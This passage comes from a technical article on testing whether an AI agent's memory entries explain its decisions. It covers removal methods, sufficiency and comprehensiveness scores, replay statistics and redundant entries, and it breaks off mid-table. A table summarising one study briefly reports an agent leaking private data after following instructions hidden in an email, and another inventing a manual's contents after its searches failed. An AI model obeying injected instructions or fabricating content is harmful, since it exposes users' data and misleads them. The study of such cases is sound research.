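Removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups. Corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant sentences or filler, barely changed success and sometimes raised it slightly. Changing the content also had little effect on two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro. *ReasoningBank*, Google Research's paper on its own memory system, reports an 8.3% advantage over memory-free agents on WebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

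This is a serious problem for the delete-only test. If symbols in the same place preserve the behaviour, the agent depended on having some text there. A tester who only deleted the lessons would see behaviour change and might wrongly conclude that the agent relied on their content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gains may come from the presence of a text block or from its style.

We can write the distinction as a sum. Let p(V) be the probability of the decision with full memory, p(V \ S) its probability after deletion, and p(V_fill) its probability when filler takes the place of the offered subset S. Then

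p(V) − p(V \ S) = [p(V) − p(V_fill)] + [p(V_fill) − p(V \ S)]

The left side is the comprehensiveness score. The first bracket is the effect of losing the content while some text remains, and the second is the effect of losing the text as well. Suppose an agent makes a decision with probability 0.90 with full memory, 0.85 with filler and 0.60 after deletion. Comprehensiveness is 0.30, but only 0.05 of it comes from losing the content. The split is approximate because filler can confuse an agent, which would inflate the first bracket. Repeating the calculation with an irrelevant but readable entry in place of the filler shows roughly how large this effect is.

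#### How far the finding goes

Of the three ways of altering lessons, corruption is less convincing than filler or irrelevant sentences because it can leave the advice usable. In the published example, tags such as "[CORRUPTED_842]" replace a few words, but most of the advice is still legible. An agent could follow it, so unchanged success after corruption is weak evidence that content doesn't matter.

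Zhao and colleagues also measured success rates, which can stay the same when some decisions get better and others get worse. Their error analysis shows that lessons sometimes affect decisions. They looked at WebArena tasks where ReasoningBank succeeded without lessons and failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the site, happened because a lesson distracted the agent from the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the map tasks, half of these failures happened because the agent jumped to a conclusion.

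In one case, a user asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent cited a lesson against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, and replied with the visible total. The paper marks this as a failure and the run without lessons as a success. But the run without lessons reported an order that another example in the paper dates to May 2023, so some of these labels may be wrong. Even so, the agent appears to have used the lesson's content. A tester therefore can't tell from the averages whether a particular lesson mattered to a particular decision, and has to compare the decisions themselves.

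On some tasks no removal method has much effect. Zhao and colleagues gave ExpeL, running on Qwen3-32B, 100 questions from each of two benchmarks that require combining several facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 62 with its memory intact and 63 to 65 under the seven alterations to that memory. On Musique it scored 48 with its memory intact and 43 to 47 after the alterations. They attribute the small differences to the model's existing knowledge.

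They also used gradients to estimate how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of the prompt. The lessons had little influence at any layer of the model, while the record of the current task dominated the later layers. When they removed the lessons but kept the heading, the influence of that part of the prompt rose in the early and middle layers and then faded. The measurement was approximate and used the last prompt of each run, but it is a reason not to treat an empty slot as equivalent to no slot.

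### Sufficiency depends on the alternatives

The keep-only test requires a similar choice about how to handle every entry outside the offered subset. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath prove in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (2026) that this kind of choice can determine whether an explanation counts as sufficient.

They start from explanations that select parts of an input. Such an explanation is sufficient if the model's output on the original input matches its average output over other inputs that share the selected parts. Nguyen and colleagues extend the idea to any explanation, including free text, by averaging over other inputs that could have had the same explanation. For an input x, an output y and an explanation e, we can write the condition as

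p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x′) q(x′ | e)

The sum runs over alternative inputs x′, and q(x′ | e) is the probability of each alternative given the explanation. Sufficiency therefore depends on the model, the method that produced the explanation, and q.

Whenever the model's output varies among the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

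Suppose someone explains the refund agent's payment to a premium customer by m2 alone, the rule that premium refunds need no approval, and no manager has approved anything. If the company serves only premium customers, every alternative memory that contains m2 also contains m1, so the agent always pays and m2 is sufficient. If only half the customers are premium, the agent pays in half of the alternatives, and m2 is insufficient. The agent and the explanation are the same in both companies, and only the replacement entries differ. The subset {m1, m2} is sufficient whatever the replacements are, because this agent pays whenever it has both entries.

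An ordinary keep-only test also assumes some q, though testers rarely state it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues as an average over altered inputs that puts all the weight on the input retaining only the rationale. Passing that test doesn't show what the agent would do with a fuller memory. An agent might pay when its memory holds only {m1, m2} but refuse when it also holds a fraud warning.

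#### Letting the model supply the alternatives

Nguyen and colleagues propose that the model itself should generate the alternatives. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the original input and explains its answer.
2. It receives the explanation and writes other inputs that would fit it.
3. It answers each of those inputs.
4. A score called SCSuff, for *self-consistent sufficiency*, compares the new distribution of outputs with the original one.

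The procedure favors the model, since the alternatives come from the model's own beliefs about which inputs fit the explanation. Even so, the model's explanations were generally insufficient. SCSuff's results agreed with targeted tests where those tests apply. In a targeted test, a tester might add a hint to a question ("the suggested answer is A"), see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the hint. Such tests detect only influences the tester thought of in advance, whereas SCSuff doesn't require anyone to specify them.

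Larger or more accurate models did not reliably explain themselves better. The paper reports only a weak correlation between SCSuff and model size, accuracy or output entropy (how spread out the model's answers are). Another abstract of the work, *Sufficiency is Relative*, describes SCSuff as uncorrelated with size and accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal state at the final token, which might help flag poor explanations.

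The experiments concerned free-text explanations, but the procedure could be adapted to memory. The tester would show the model the offered subset, ask it to write plausible entries to accompany it, and replay the decision with several such sets. But the model may write entries that favour the same decision. For example, if the subset contains a manager's approval, the model might invent a loyal customer with many justified complaints. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that the altered input for the ordinary sufficiency score is built without using the model, and SCSuff lacks that independence.

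Taking the companion entries from other customers' retrieved sets would avoid this, and the entries would also reflect what the agent encounters in use. The tester would still need to drop any that contradict or repeat the offered subset.

### Inputs outside the model's normal range

An older and more general objection to these tests is that a model may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data, and inputs with pieces missing are often unlike it. Hase, Xie and Bansal made this argument about text classifiers in 2021. A review cut to a handful of words to measure sufficiency is "out-of-distribution", meaning outside the range of inputs the model was trained on. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, also identifies distribution shift as a major concern about evaluating explanations by altering inputs.

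The objection is weaker for whole memory entries than for words. Retrieved sets vary in size, and an agent that usually receives six records may well have received three on other occasions. A prompt with one complete record fewer is therefore probably an ordinary input, unlike one containing sentence fragments or a row of dollar signs. An empty memory may still be unusual for an agent that has been in service for months, which is a particular concern for keep-only tests of very small subsets. The tester can check the agent's logs to see whether retrieved sets of that size occur in normal use.

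#### Retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a direct solution for image classifiers in 2019. They removed the supposedly important features from both the training and test data, trained a new model, and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the new model was trained on altered inputs, the altered test inputs are normal for it.

But retraining produces a different model from the one whose decision we wanted to explain. The new model may learn to use evidence that the original ignored, so its accuracy shows whether other evidence could replace the removed information. Retraining is also impossible for most agents that run on a commercial model behind an interface. Where the weights are available, a tester could fine-tune the model on prompts with missing entries, but any change in the decision might then come from the fine-tuning.

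#### Plausible replacements

A replacement that looks like a normal entry avoids most of the oddity. *MemHarness* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to alter one fact in an observation so that a stored memory no longer applies, while keeping the style, names, identifiers and length, and avoiding gibberish. *MemHarness* uses the prompt to change the agent's current observation, but the same instructions would work for rewriting a memory entry.

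The drawback of a plausible replacement is that it also gives the agent information. An irrelevant entry is safer than a contradictory one, but it can still interfere, as the unrelated advice did in the web-browsing study by Chen and colleagues. The tester should try several irrelevant entries so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one.

#### Rebuilding the history

Sometimes the most natural replacement is the memory the agent would have had without the entry. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) develops this idea for deleting information from running agents. Because summaries and plans derived from a record survive its deletion, the paper requires more than deleting the record. The agent's future behaviour should be indistinguishable from that of a twin that never observed the information.

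The system restores a saved state from just before the two histories diverge, removes the information, and replays the rest. If the histories diverge at step τ of a session with T steps, the replay takes T − τ + 1 steps, and the paper proves that no method can use fewer. Tools with real consequences run in a shadow mode during the replay.

This requires no retraining and leaves no unexplained gaps, but it does require checkpoints and a record of what the agent derived from each entry, which many systems won't have. It also tests a claim about the agent's history. Deleting an entry from the prompt the agent actually received is still the more direct test of whether the agent depended on that entry in the prompt.

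#### Agreement across methods

If an agent's model can't be retrained, evaluators can still run the same test with several removal methods. Each method has its own quirks, so a result that holds under all of them is unlikely to be an artefact of one. The results can disagree, though. On JointCoreBench, a benchmark of methods for finding the entries behind a decision, the ranking of those methods reverses when the removal method changes.

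When the methods disagree, the pattern often suggests why. These are the most likely readings for a delete-only test:

| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The decision changes under deletion, filler and irrelevant entries | The agent needed the content |
| It changes under deletion only | The agent needed some text in that place |
| It changes under filler only | The agent reacted to the filler |
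| It changes only when the entry has a contrary value | The agent reads the entry but can decide without it |
| It changes in the sham control | The agent is too sensitive or too noisy for this test |

The agent's written reasoning can help here. If it remarks that a record seems damaged or missing, the tester should count that replay separately.

### A rule for choosing and reporting the method

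Testers should choose at least two removal methods before running any replay. In the first test, they delete the entries whole and repair anything that would reveal the gap, such as numbering, counts and headings. In the second, they replace the entries with unrelated ones of similar length and format, taken from real memory if possible. They should credit the content of the offered subset only if the decision changes in both tests.

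A keep-only test should use two sets of replays, with the remaining entries deleted in one and replaced with unrelated entries in the other. The offered subset should preserve the decision in both. Changing a value is appropriate when the explanation is that a specific value mattered, such as an invoice total of 40 euros, and should be reported as a separate test. Filler and empty slots are mainly useful for finding out why two other methods disagree.

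The report should give the exact replacement text, or the procedure that generated it, along with the result for each method and for the sham control. Averaging the methods into one number would hide any disagreement between them. For the refund agent, with {m1, m2, m3} as the offered subset, a report of the delete-only test could be as short as this:

> With the entries deleted and the rest renumbered, the agent issued no refund in any of 20 replays. It also issued none in 20 replays with the entries replaced by three delivery notes from other tickets. With the entries taken out and put back unchanged, it issued a refund in all 20 replays.

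## Computing and reading the scores

Replays of a real agent rarely agree as neatly as 20 out of 20. Suppose the refund agent now runs on a model whose output varies, so it follows its rule most of the time but not always. The offered subset is {m1, m2}, the customer's premium status and the rule that premium refunds need no approval. A tester replays the decision 20 times under each of five conditions and gets these invented counts:

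| Memory in the replay | Refunds in 20 replays | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 19 | 0.95 |
| No memory | 2 | 0.10 |
| Only m1 and m2 | 18 | 0.90 |
| m1 and m2 deleted | 18 | 0.90 |
| m1, m2 and m3 deleted | 3 | 0.15 |

### From a verdict to a difference in probability

The crudest score records whether the decision changed in a single replay. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary score subsets this way. It suits their models, which don't sample and always output the label with the higher score. They count an invalid reply as a mismatch. This is cautious in their procedure, which keeps the entries it was about to drop when it finds a mismatch. In a delete-only test, the same rule would make the explanation look better than it is, because a garbled reply would count as a changed decision. Testers should count invalid replies separately.

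At the rates above, a tester who ran a single keep-only replay would reject {m1, m2} one time in ten, and a single replay with full memory would differ from the original decision one time in twenty. The tester therefore needs a rate for every condition, including full memory, since the original refund was only one run and doesn't show that the full-memory rate is 1.

With p(M) for the probability of a refund given memory M, the two scores for the offered subset S are:

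sufficiency gap = p(V) − p(S) = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

comprehensiveness = p(V) − p(V \ S) = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

**A low sufficiency gap is good, and so is a high comprehensiveness.** The two scores here are equally low, so the sufficiency gap supports the explanation and the comprehensiveness counts against it. The subset {m1, m2} nearly reproduces the refund by itself, but deleting it changes almost nothing, because m3 is enough for a refund. Deleting m3 as well raises comprehensiveness to 0.80.

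Either score can be negative. DeYoung and colleagues note that negative comprehensiveness means the model was more confident without the rationale, which is odd if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency gaps are easier to explain. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the gap for LIME's rationales averaged −0.079, so the model was more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole passage. The same would happen to an agent if its other memory entries weighed against its decision, as a fraud warning would in the refund case.

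### Log-probabilities of the recorded action

If the model returns token probabilities, the tester can compute the probability of the recorded action without sampling. For an action a with tokens t₁ to tₙ,

log p(a | M) = Σ log p(tₖ | M, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use such log-probabilities to train language models to cite the right sentences of a document. They keep the question and the earlier part of the answer in place, and change only which sentences of the document the model can see. In the notation for memory, their two scores are:

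Drop(S) = log p(a | V) − log p(a | V \ S)

Hold(S) = log p(a | S) − log p(a | V)

Drop is comprehensiveness on a log scale. Hold is the sufficiency gap on a log scale with its sign reversed, so a high Hold is good.

The log scale separates cases that look alike as probabilities, but it can also exaggerate small differences. With natural logarithms, a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.90 is a change of 0.05, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.15 is a change of 1.85. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a change of 4.6, although the agent still almost never takes the action. The tester should therefore report the probabilities alongside the logs.

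Actions with many tokens cause a worse problem. Suppose the recorded refund call includes the note "approved by manager". Without m3, the agent has no reason to write that note, so the probability of the exact string falls sharply even if the agent still pays the refund with a different note. The tester would then report a large Drop for m3 even though only the wording depended on it. To avoid this, the tester can score only the tokens that determine the decision, such as the tool name, or sample whole actions and count those that meet the rule for "same decision".

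Longer actions also tend to have lower probabilities, so Subrahmanyam and Choudhary average the log-probability per token when they compare labels. But averaging can dilute a large change in the one token that matters if the action also contains thirty tokens of routine formatting. The choice of labels can also affect the results. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary compared two methods of selecting memory on 108 tasks. With Mistral-3.1-24B, one method had a higher task success rate than the other (59.3% to 56.5%) when the model scored the names of the actions, but a lower one (52.8% to 54.6%) when it scored the letters A and B.

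The agent's written reasoning is also a problem here because it may repeat the deleted entry, but scoring the action without the reasoning makes the model skip a step it normally takes. Averaging over freshly generated reasoning avoids both problems, but this is the same as running replays and counting how often the agent takes the action. Counting is also the only option with hosted models that don't return token probabilities, or that return them for only a few candidate tokens.

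### Dividing by the effect of all memory

A small sufficiency gap can also come from a default decision that the agent would make even with an empty memory. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found this problem in a classifier of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It predicted "no attack" even for an empty comment, so an empty rationale for that prediction counted as almost perfectly sufficient.

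Their solution is to divide by what they call the null difference, the model's probability on the full input minus its probability on an empty one. For memory this is the effect of all memory, p(V) − p(∅), which is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 in the refund case. Leaving out a clipping step, the normalised scores are:

share preserved = [p(S) − p(∅)] / [p(V) − p(∅)] = 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94

share removed = [p(V) − p(V \ S)] / [p(V) − p(∅)] = 0.05 / 0.85 = 0.06

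So {m1, m2} alone preserves 94% of the effect of memory, and deleting it removes 6%. Deleting {m1, m2, m3} removes 94%. Higher scores are better on both tests.

Normalising changed some of the conclusions Carton and colleagues had drawn from the raw scores. Rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty rationale. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, removing the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. This difference disappeared after normalisation, which suggests it came from the model's bias toward "supported".

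The direction of the score differs between papers: Carton and colleagues define sufficiency as 1 minus the gap. The versions so far run in these directions:

| Score | Formula | Good value |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency gap (DeYoung and colleagues) | p(V) − p(S) | low |
| Sufficiency (Carton and colleagues) | 1 − max(0, p(V) − p(S)) | high |
| Hold (Chuang and colleagues) | log p(S) − log p(V) | high |
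| Comprehensiveness | p(V) − p(V \ S) | high |
| Drop (Chuang and colleagues) | log p(V) − log p(V \ S) | high |

The max in the second row sets negative gaps to zero, and Carton and colleagues do the same with comprehensiveness. This keeps the scores between 0 and 1 but biases averages of noisy estimates. For example, if deleting a subset has no effect, the agent might decide the same way in 90% of replays with or without it. With 20 replays per condition, the positive and negative errors would cancel over many decisions, but setting the negative ones to zero first makes average comprehensiveness about 0.04 instead of 0. Any clipping should therefore come after averaging.

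Normalised scores are unstable when memory has little effect. If the agent had refunded in 18 of 20 replays with no memory, the denominator would be 0.05, equivalent to one replay, and a single different outcome could move the preserved share from 1 to 0. In that case the tester should report that memory barely affected the decision and leave the ratio out.

The no-memory run also needs a removal method. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same normalised scores with a zeroed-out sequence as the empty input. A tester who replaces omitted entries with unrelated ones should fill the whole memory with unrelated entries for the no-memory run, because otherwise the numerator and denominator measure different things.

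*Memory as Belief* (2026), which presents a memory system called BEAM, compares scoring each memory by what it adds to an empty context with scoring it by the effect of removing it alone from the full set. Removal gave more reliable signals for training the system to choose memories, because adding a memory to an empty context misses how memories interact.

#### Comparing different agents

Dividing by the effect of all memory doesn't make scores comparable between agents. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the best score any explanation could get depends on how the model combines its inputs. They take two toy models with four binary inputs, all equal to 1:

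f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

Edin and colleagues delete the inputs one at a time and average the fall in output over the four steps. The best possible order gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 for f₃ and 0.925 for f₄. Even a perfect explanation scores lower for f₃, because deleting x₁ has no effect while x₂ remains. The ranking reverses for the sufficiency gap, where lower is better and the best value is 0.325 for f₃ and 0.65 for f₄. On real data, the upper limit on comprehensiveness averaged 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared such scores across models.

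They rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could produce:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding the exact limits means checking every order, so for long texts a search that follows only the most promising orders approximates the limits. Exact limits are easier to find for a small memory. Six entries have 720 orders but only 64 subsets, and the tester can work out the score for every order from the subset scores. At 20 replays per subset, that still takes 1,280 replays, which is a lot for one decision. The tester can use fewer replays by comparing rival explanations of the same decision and not ranking agents by their raw scores.

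### How many replays are enough

Twenty replays give only a rough estimate. For an observed rate p̂ in n replays, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate that works well near 0 and 1, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives about 0.70 to 0.97 for 18 refunds in 20 replays and about 0.76 to 0.99 for 19 in 20, so the two ranges overlap almost entirely. Combining them gives an interval of about −0.15 to 0.26 for the sufficiency gap of {m1, m2}. The data are therefore consistent with a subset that reproduces the decision perfectly and with one that loses a quarter of the refunds. The comprehensiveness of {m1, m2, m3} is much clearer, with an estimate of 0.80 and an interval of about 0.52 to 0.91.

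To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.95 and 0.90, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs in each condition about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 430 replays.

Few decisions justify that many replays. Usually the tester only needs to show that the gap is small enough to ignore, not that it differs from zero. If the true gap is 0.05, a one-sided 5% test with about 85 replays per condition has an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 0.15. The tester has to choose that limit in advance. Failing to find a significant gap in 20 replays doesn't show that the gap is small, because a test with so few replays would often miss even a fairly large one.

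*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work in which about five repetitions made benchmark estimates much more stable, and argues that games against other agents need more. Five may be enough for a benchmark because its score averages over many questions. The same holds when someone scores an explanation method, or the factors that agents name as their own reasons, over hundreds of decisions. In that case, replaying each decision a few times is a better use of the budget than replaying one decision hundreds of times. But the precision of a claim about a single refund depends on how many times that decision is replayed, because results from other cases can't improve it.

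### Measuring the noise floor

Fixing the seed and turning off random sampling may not make replays identical. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports a test that sent one byte-identical request 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies contained three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 programs matched the true environment exactly. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), two identical batches of requests, sent seconds apart with the same seeds, disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates of how much a given token mattered. That experiment used mathematics problems and concentrated on tokens where the model was nearly undecided, so the disagreement rate is probably lower for clear-cut decisions.

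A second batch of replays with full memory serves as a control. Any difference between the two full-memory batches is noise, and a subset's effect has to be clearly larger to count. For the refund agent, two batches of 20 full-memory replays would differ by at least one refund about 70% of the time. The sufficiency gap of 0.05 is therefore no larger than a difference the tester would often see without changing anything. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* recommends reporting this noise level in every case, since measuring it requires only one extra batch.

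*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing a social-deduction game, includes this control. The researchers saved the state of each game at the start of every day, then replayed the day with one player's speech rewritten. Their model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so for each player and day they also ran two replays without rewriting and compared the rewritten replays with those. They reused saved replies up to the first rewritten speech so that the replays could not differ before that point.

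Estimating the noise floor from only a few runs saves money but can make the estimate unreliable. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline setting three times and judged 15 modified settings, run once each, against the baseline's noise. This assumes that the modifications leave the noise unchanged, which the paper checked by running nine other modified settings three times each. With only three runs, if the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

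The assumption of equal noise is also doubtful for yes-or-no decisions, because their variance, p(1 − p), depends on the probability p of a yes. An agent that refunds 95% of the time varies little, but if deleting an entry lowers that rate to 50%, the standard deviation more than doubles. Testers should therefore calculate an interval for each condition instead of applying the full-memory noise estimate to all of them.

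Pairing the replays can make the differences less noisy. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) starts two branches from the same saved state and couples their later random draws, so some of the random variation is shared and cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. The coupling helps only if the seeds control the system's randomness.

Adding replays doesn't correct an error that shifts them all in the same direction. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for training software-engineering agents, tested averaging by deliberately making some replayed steps imperfect. Averaging two replays instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of performance at the same noise level. But that noise was roughly symmetric, and the paper warns that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift. If every keep-only prompt still gives the number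 of records as six but shows only two, running 400 replays will reduce the random error in the score but won't remove the effect of that mismatch on the agent.

### Random subsets and the size of the explanation

Passing a test means little unless most other subsets of the same size fail it. The refund agent has six entries, which form 15 possible pairs. Under its rule, a pair passes the keep-only test if it contains m3 or consists of m1 and m2. Six of the 15 pairs pass, so {m1, m2} passes a test that a randomly chosen pair would pass 40% of the time. A pair passes the delete-only test only if it contains m3 and either m1 or m2, and 2 of the 15 pairs do.

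The chance of passing rises quickly with size:

| Entries in the subset | Pass keep-only | Pass delete-only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| 3 | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 4 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| 5 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The last row follows from the definitions. If S is the whole memory, the sufficiency gap is p(V) − p(V) = 0, and comprehensiveness is p(V) − p(∅) = 0.85, the entire effect of memory. Both normalised scores equal 1. An explanation that includes every entry therefore scores perfectly, so a score cannot be interpreted without the size of the subset. When entries differ in length, the report should give the number of tokens as well as the number of entries.

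A system that learns from these scores may learn to raise them by citing more text. Chuang and colleagues generated up to ten candidate citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest Drop plus Hold, which tended to select longer citations. They excluded candidates of more than 384 tokens unless these came from a single sentence. Before training a model on the selected citations, they padded the rejected ones with random neighbouring sentences so that the model couldn't succeed just by citing more.

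Random selection is an established baseline. DeYoung and colleagues compared each method's rationales with rationales from random word scores, averaged over ten runs. On FEVER, attention weights scored 0.037 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.034 for the random baseline, and both had a sufficiency gap of 0.122. Attention was hardly better than chance on that dataset, which a reader couldn't have guessed from its scores alone. LIME was clearly better, with a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency gap of 0.014.

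Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, used the same control for something closer to memory entries. Their system, RExC, retrieves snippets of background knowledge from a generative model and selects a few to make and explain its prediction. On COSe, a set of commonsense questions, the selected snippets scored 0.36 on comprehensiveness, against 0.14 for random snippets, and had a sufficiency gap of 0.08, against 0.43. These scores are changes in accuracy after retraining the model without the snippets or with only the snippets, so they show that the selection was useful on average but do not show that it explains any single answer.

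Random subsets become too easy to beat as memories grow. In memories of 8 to 64 records, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary found that only 16.2% of random four-record sets contained the evidence that the task's rule required, compared with 94.4% of sets made up of the four records most relevant to the task. An explanation should therefore also beat an equal number of top-ranked entries from retrieval, since anyone can identify those without knowing why the agent made its decision.

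#### Scoring several sizes

If an explanation ranks entries by importance, the tester can score the top one, the top two, and so on. DeYoung and colleagues do this for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. With a handful of memory entries, printing every value is more informative than averaging them, because readers often want to know the subset size at which the decision changes.

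Carton and colleagues instead remove parts of a fixed rationale at random, in steps of 5%. They read a slow fall in both sufficiency and necessity as a sign that the rationale contains irrelevant material. For example, if the explanation of the refund is {m3, m4, m5}, dropping one entry at random leaves m3 in place two times out of three, and the agent then still pays. If the explanation were {m3} alone, dropping its only entry would always stop the refund.

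### Temporal gain, Drop and Hold in agent trajectories

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies log-probability scores to whole agent trajectories. In one example, which resembles the refund case, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund because its memory contains high ratings for earlier refunds. Methods that look for errors would find nothing to explain here, because no step fails.

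Their method has two stages. It first divides the trajectory into components, each a single observation or action, such as a user message, a tool result or a memory retrieval. It then reveals them one at a time and records how likely the final action a has become:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The difference gᵢ is the *temporal gain* of component i. In the second stage, the method takes the components with the largest gains and scores each sentence s in them. With C for the trajectory up to and including that component,

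Drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C \ s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C)

The final score of a sentence is the sum of the two.

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight trajectories from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They designed seven of the cases and took the eighth, a web-research case, from an existing benchmark. Three cases depend on memory and five on tools.

| Case | What the agent did | Text that scored high |
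|---|---|---|
| Spending advice | Recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be frugal | The user's report that an expensive laptop had paid off |
| Parcel delivery | Moved a delivery to the garage in heavy rain | Updated memory fields for weather and risk |
| Fitness coaching | Chose gentle exercises over heavy lifting | Its own earlier reply about a knee injury |
| Reading email | Leaked private data | Instructions hidden in the email |
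| Document questions | Answered correctly | The questions and the matching lines of the document |
| Web research | Gave the wrong country, Belarus | A search result with "Belarusian" in its title |
| Training manual | Invented the contents after its searches failed | Details in the user's own request |
| Adding up costs | Calculated the right total | The rows of the purchasing file |

For a quantitative comparison, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. Drop plus Hold ranked a correct sentence first 93.75% of the time. Deleting one sentence at a time did so 81.25% of the time, as did ContextCite, which fits a simple linear model to the results of many random deletions. Drop plus Hold always had a correct sentence in its top three, and each of the other two methods did 93.75% of the time.

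The evidence is weak. All these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 scored components, so the lead over the simpler methods is probably only two components. The annotators also judged which sentences looked influential, which measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human ratings applies here, especially because keeping only unanimous choices favours cases where the influence is obvious. The case studies have the same weakness, since a careful reader would probably have picked each highlighted passage anyway.

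#### Temporal gain depends on order

The refund example shows a problem with the first stage. Suppose, for simplicity, that the refund probability is 0.10 until the agent has either m3 or both m1 and m2, then 0.90, and 0.95 once it has all three. The temporal gains then depend on which entry comes first:

| Order of the entries | Gain of m1 | Gain of m2 | Gain of m3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1, m2, m3 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.05 |
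| m2, m1, m3 | 2.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| m3, m1, m2 | 0 | 0.05 | 2.20 |

The gains always add up to 2.25, the natural log of 0.95/0.10, but almost all of that total comes from whichever entry completes the first sufficient set. An entry that confirms information the agent already had adds almost nothing.

Qian and colleagues argue that attribution should respect the order in which an agent's steps happened. That is reasonable for a tool result that arrived after a user's message, but it doesn't help with retrieved memory, where several entries enter the prompt together in an order that may reflect only a similarity ranking. A tester who uses temporal gain on memory should treat the retrieved set as one component, or shuffle the entries and check whether the same ones still score highest.

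#### What the sum of Drop and Hold hides

Chuang and colleagues point out that the full-context term cancels when the two scores are added. For memory, what remains is

Drop(S) + Hold(S) = log p(a | S) − log p(a | V \ S)

The sum compares the subset with the rest of the memory and no longer depends on what the agent did with its full memory, so quite different subsets can get the same total. The table uses the refund rates from the start of this section and adds a variant of the agent that has no m3 and refunds at the full rate only when it has both m1 and m2.

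| Subset | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {m1, m2}, original agent: enough but not needed | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| {m1}, variant without m3: needed but not enough | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the sums would conclude that the two subsets play the same role. The keep-only and delete-only tests are meant to distinguish such cases.

Qian and colleagues' formula for Hold also conditions on the sentence alone, without the user's request or the agent's instructions. A sentence could then score badly simply because the prompt no longer states the task. The keep-only test for memory leaves the rest of the prompt in place, just as Chuang and colleagues keep the question.

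Adding the scores makes more sense for Chuang and colleagues' purpose, since choosing one citation from ten requires a single number to rank them by. An explanation of a decision should give Drop and Hold separately, along with the probabilities they are computed from.

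## Entries that back each other up or work only together

The refund agent pays nothing when its memory is empty, but deleting any one of its six entries leaves the refund unchanged. This is because m3 is enough without m1 and m2, and m1 and m2 together are enough without m3. Such combinations are easiest to see without noise, so we again assume that the agent always follows its rule.

### Five patterns

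Take two entries, a and b, in a larger memory whose other entries are irrelevant unless the rule mentions them.

- **Redundancy:** either entry is enough, as when two managers have each approved the same refund.
- **Conjunction:** the agent needs both, as with m1 and m2.
- **Threshold:** the agent needs a certain number of entries, such as approvals from two of three reviewers (a, b and c) before it merges a code change.
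- **Exclusive-or:** the agent acts if it has exactly one of the two. Suppose its job is to switch off a lamp that was off in the morning, and each entry records one press of the button. After one press the lamp is on and the agent acts. After two it is off again.
- **Cancellation:** b withdraws what a calls for, as when "book the Friday flight" is followed by "the trip is off".

Each cell in the table gives the keep-only result first and the delete-only result second. "The rest" means every entry except a and b.

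| Pattern | Decision with full memory | One entry | The pair | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
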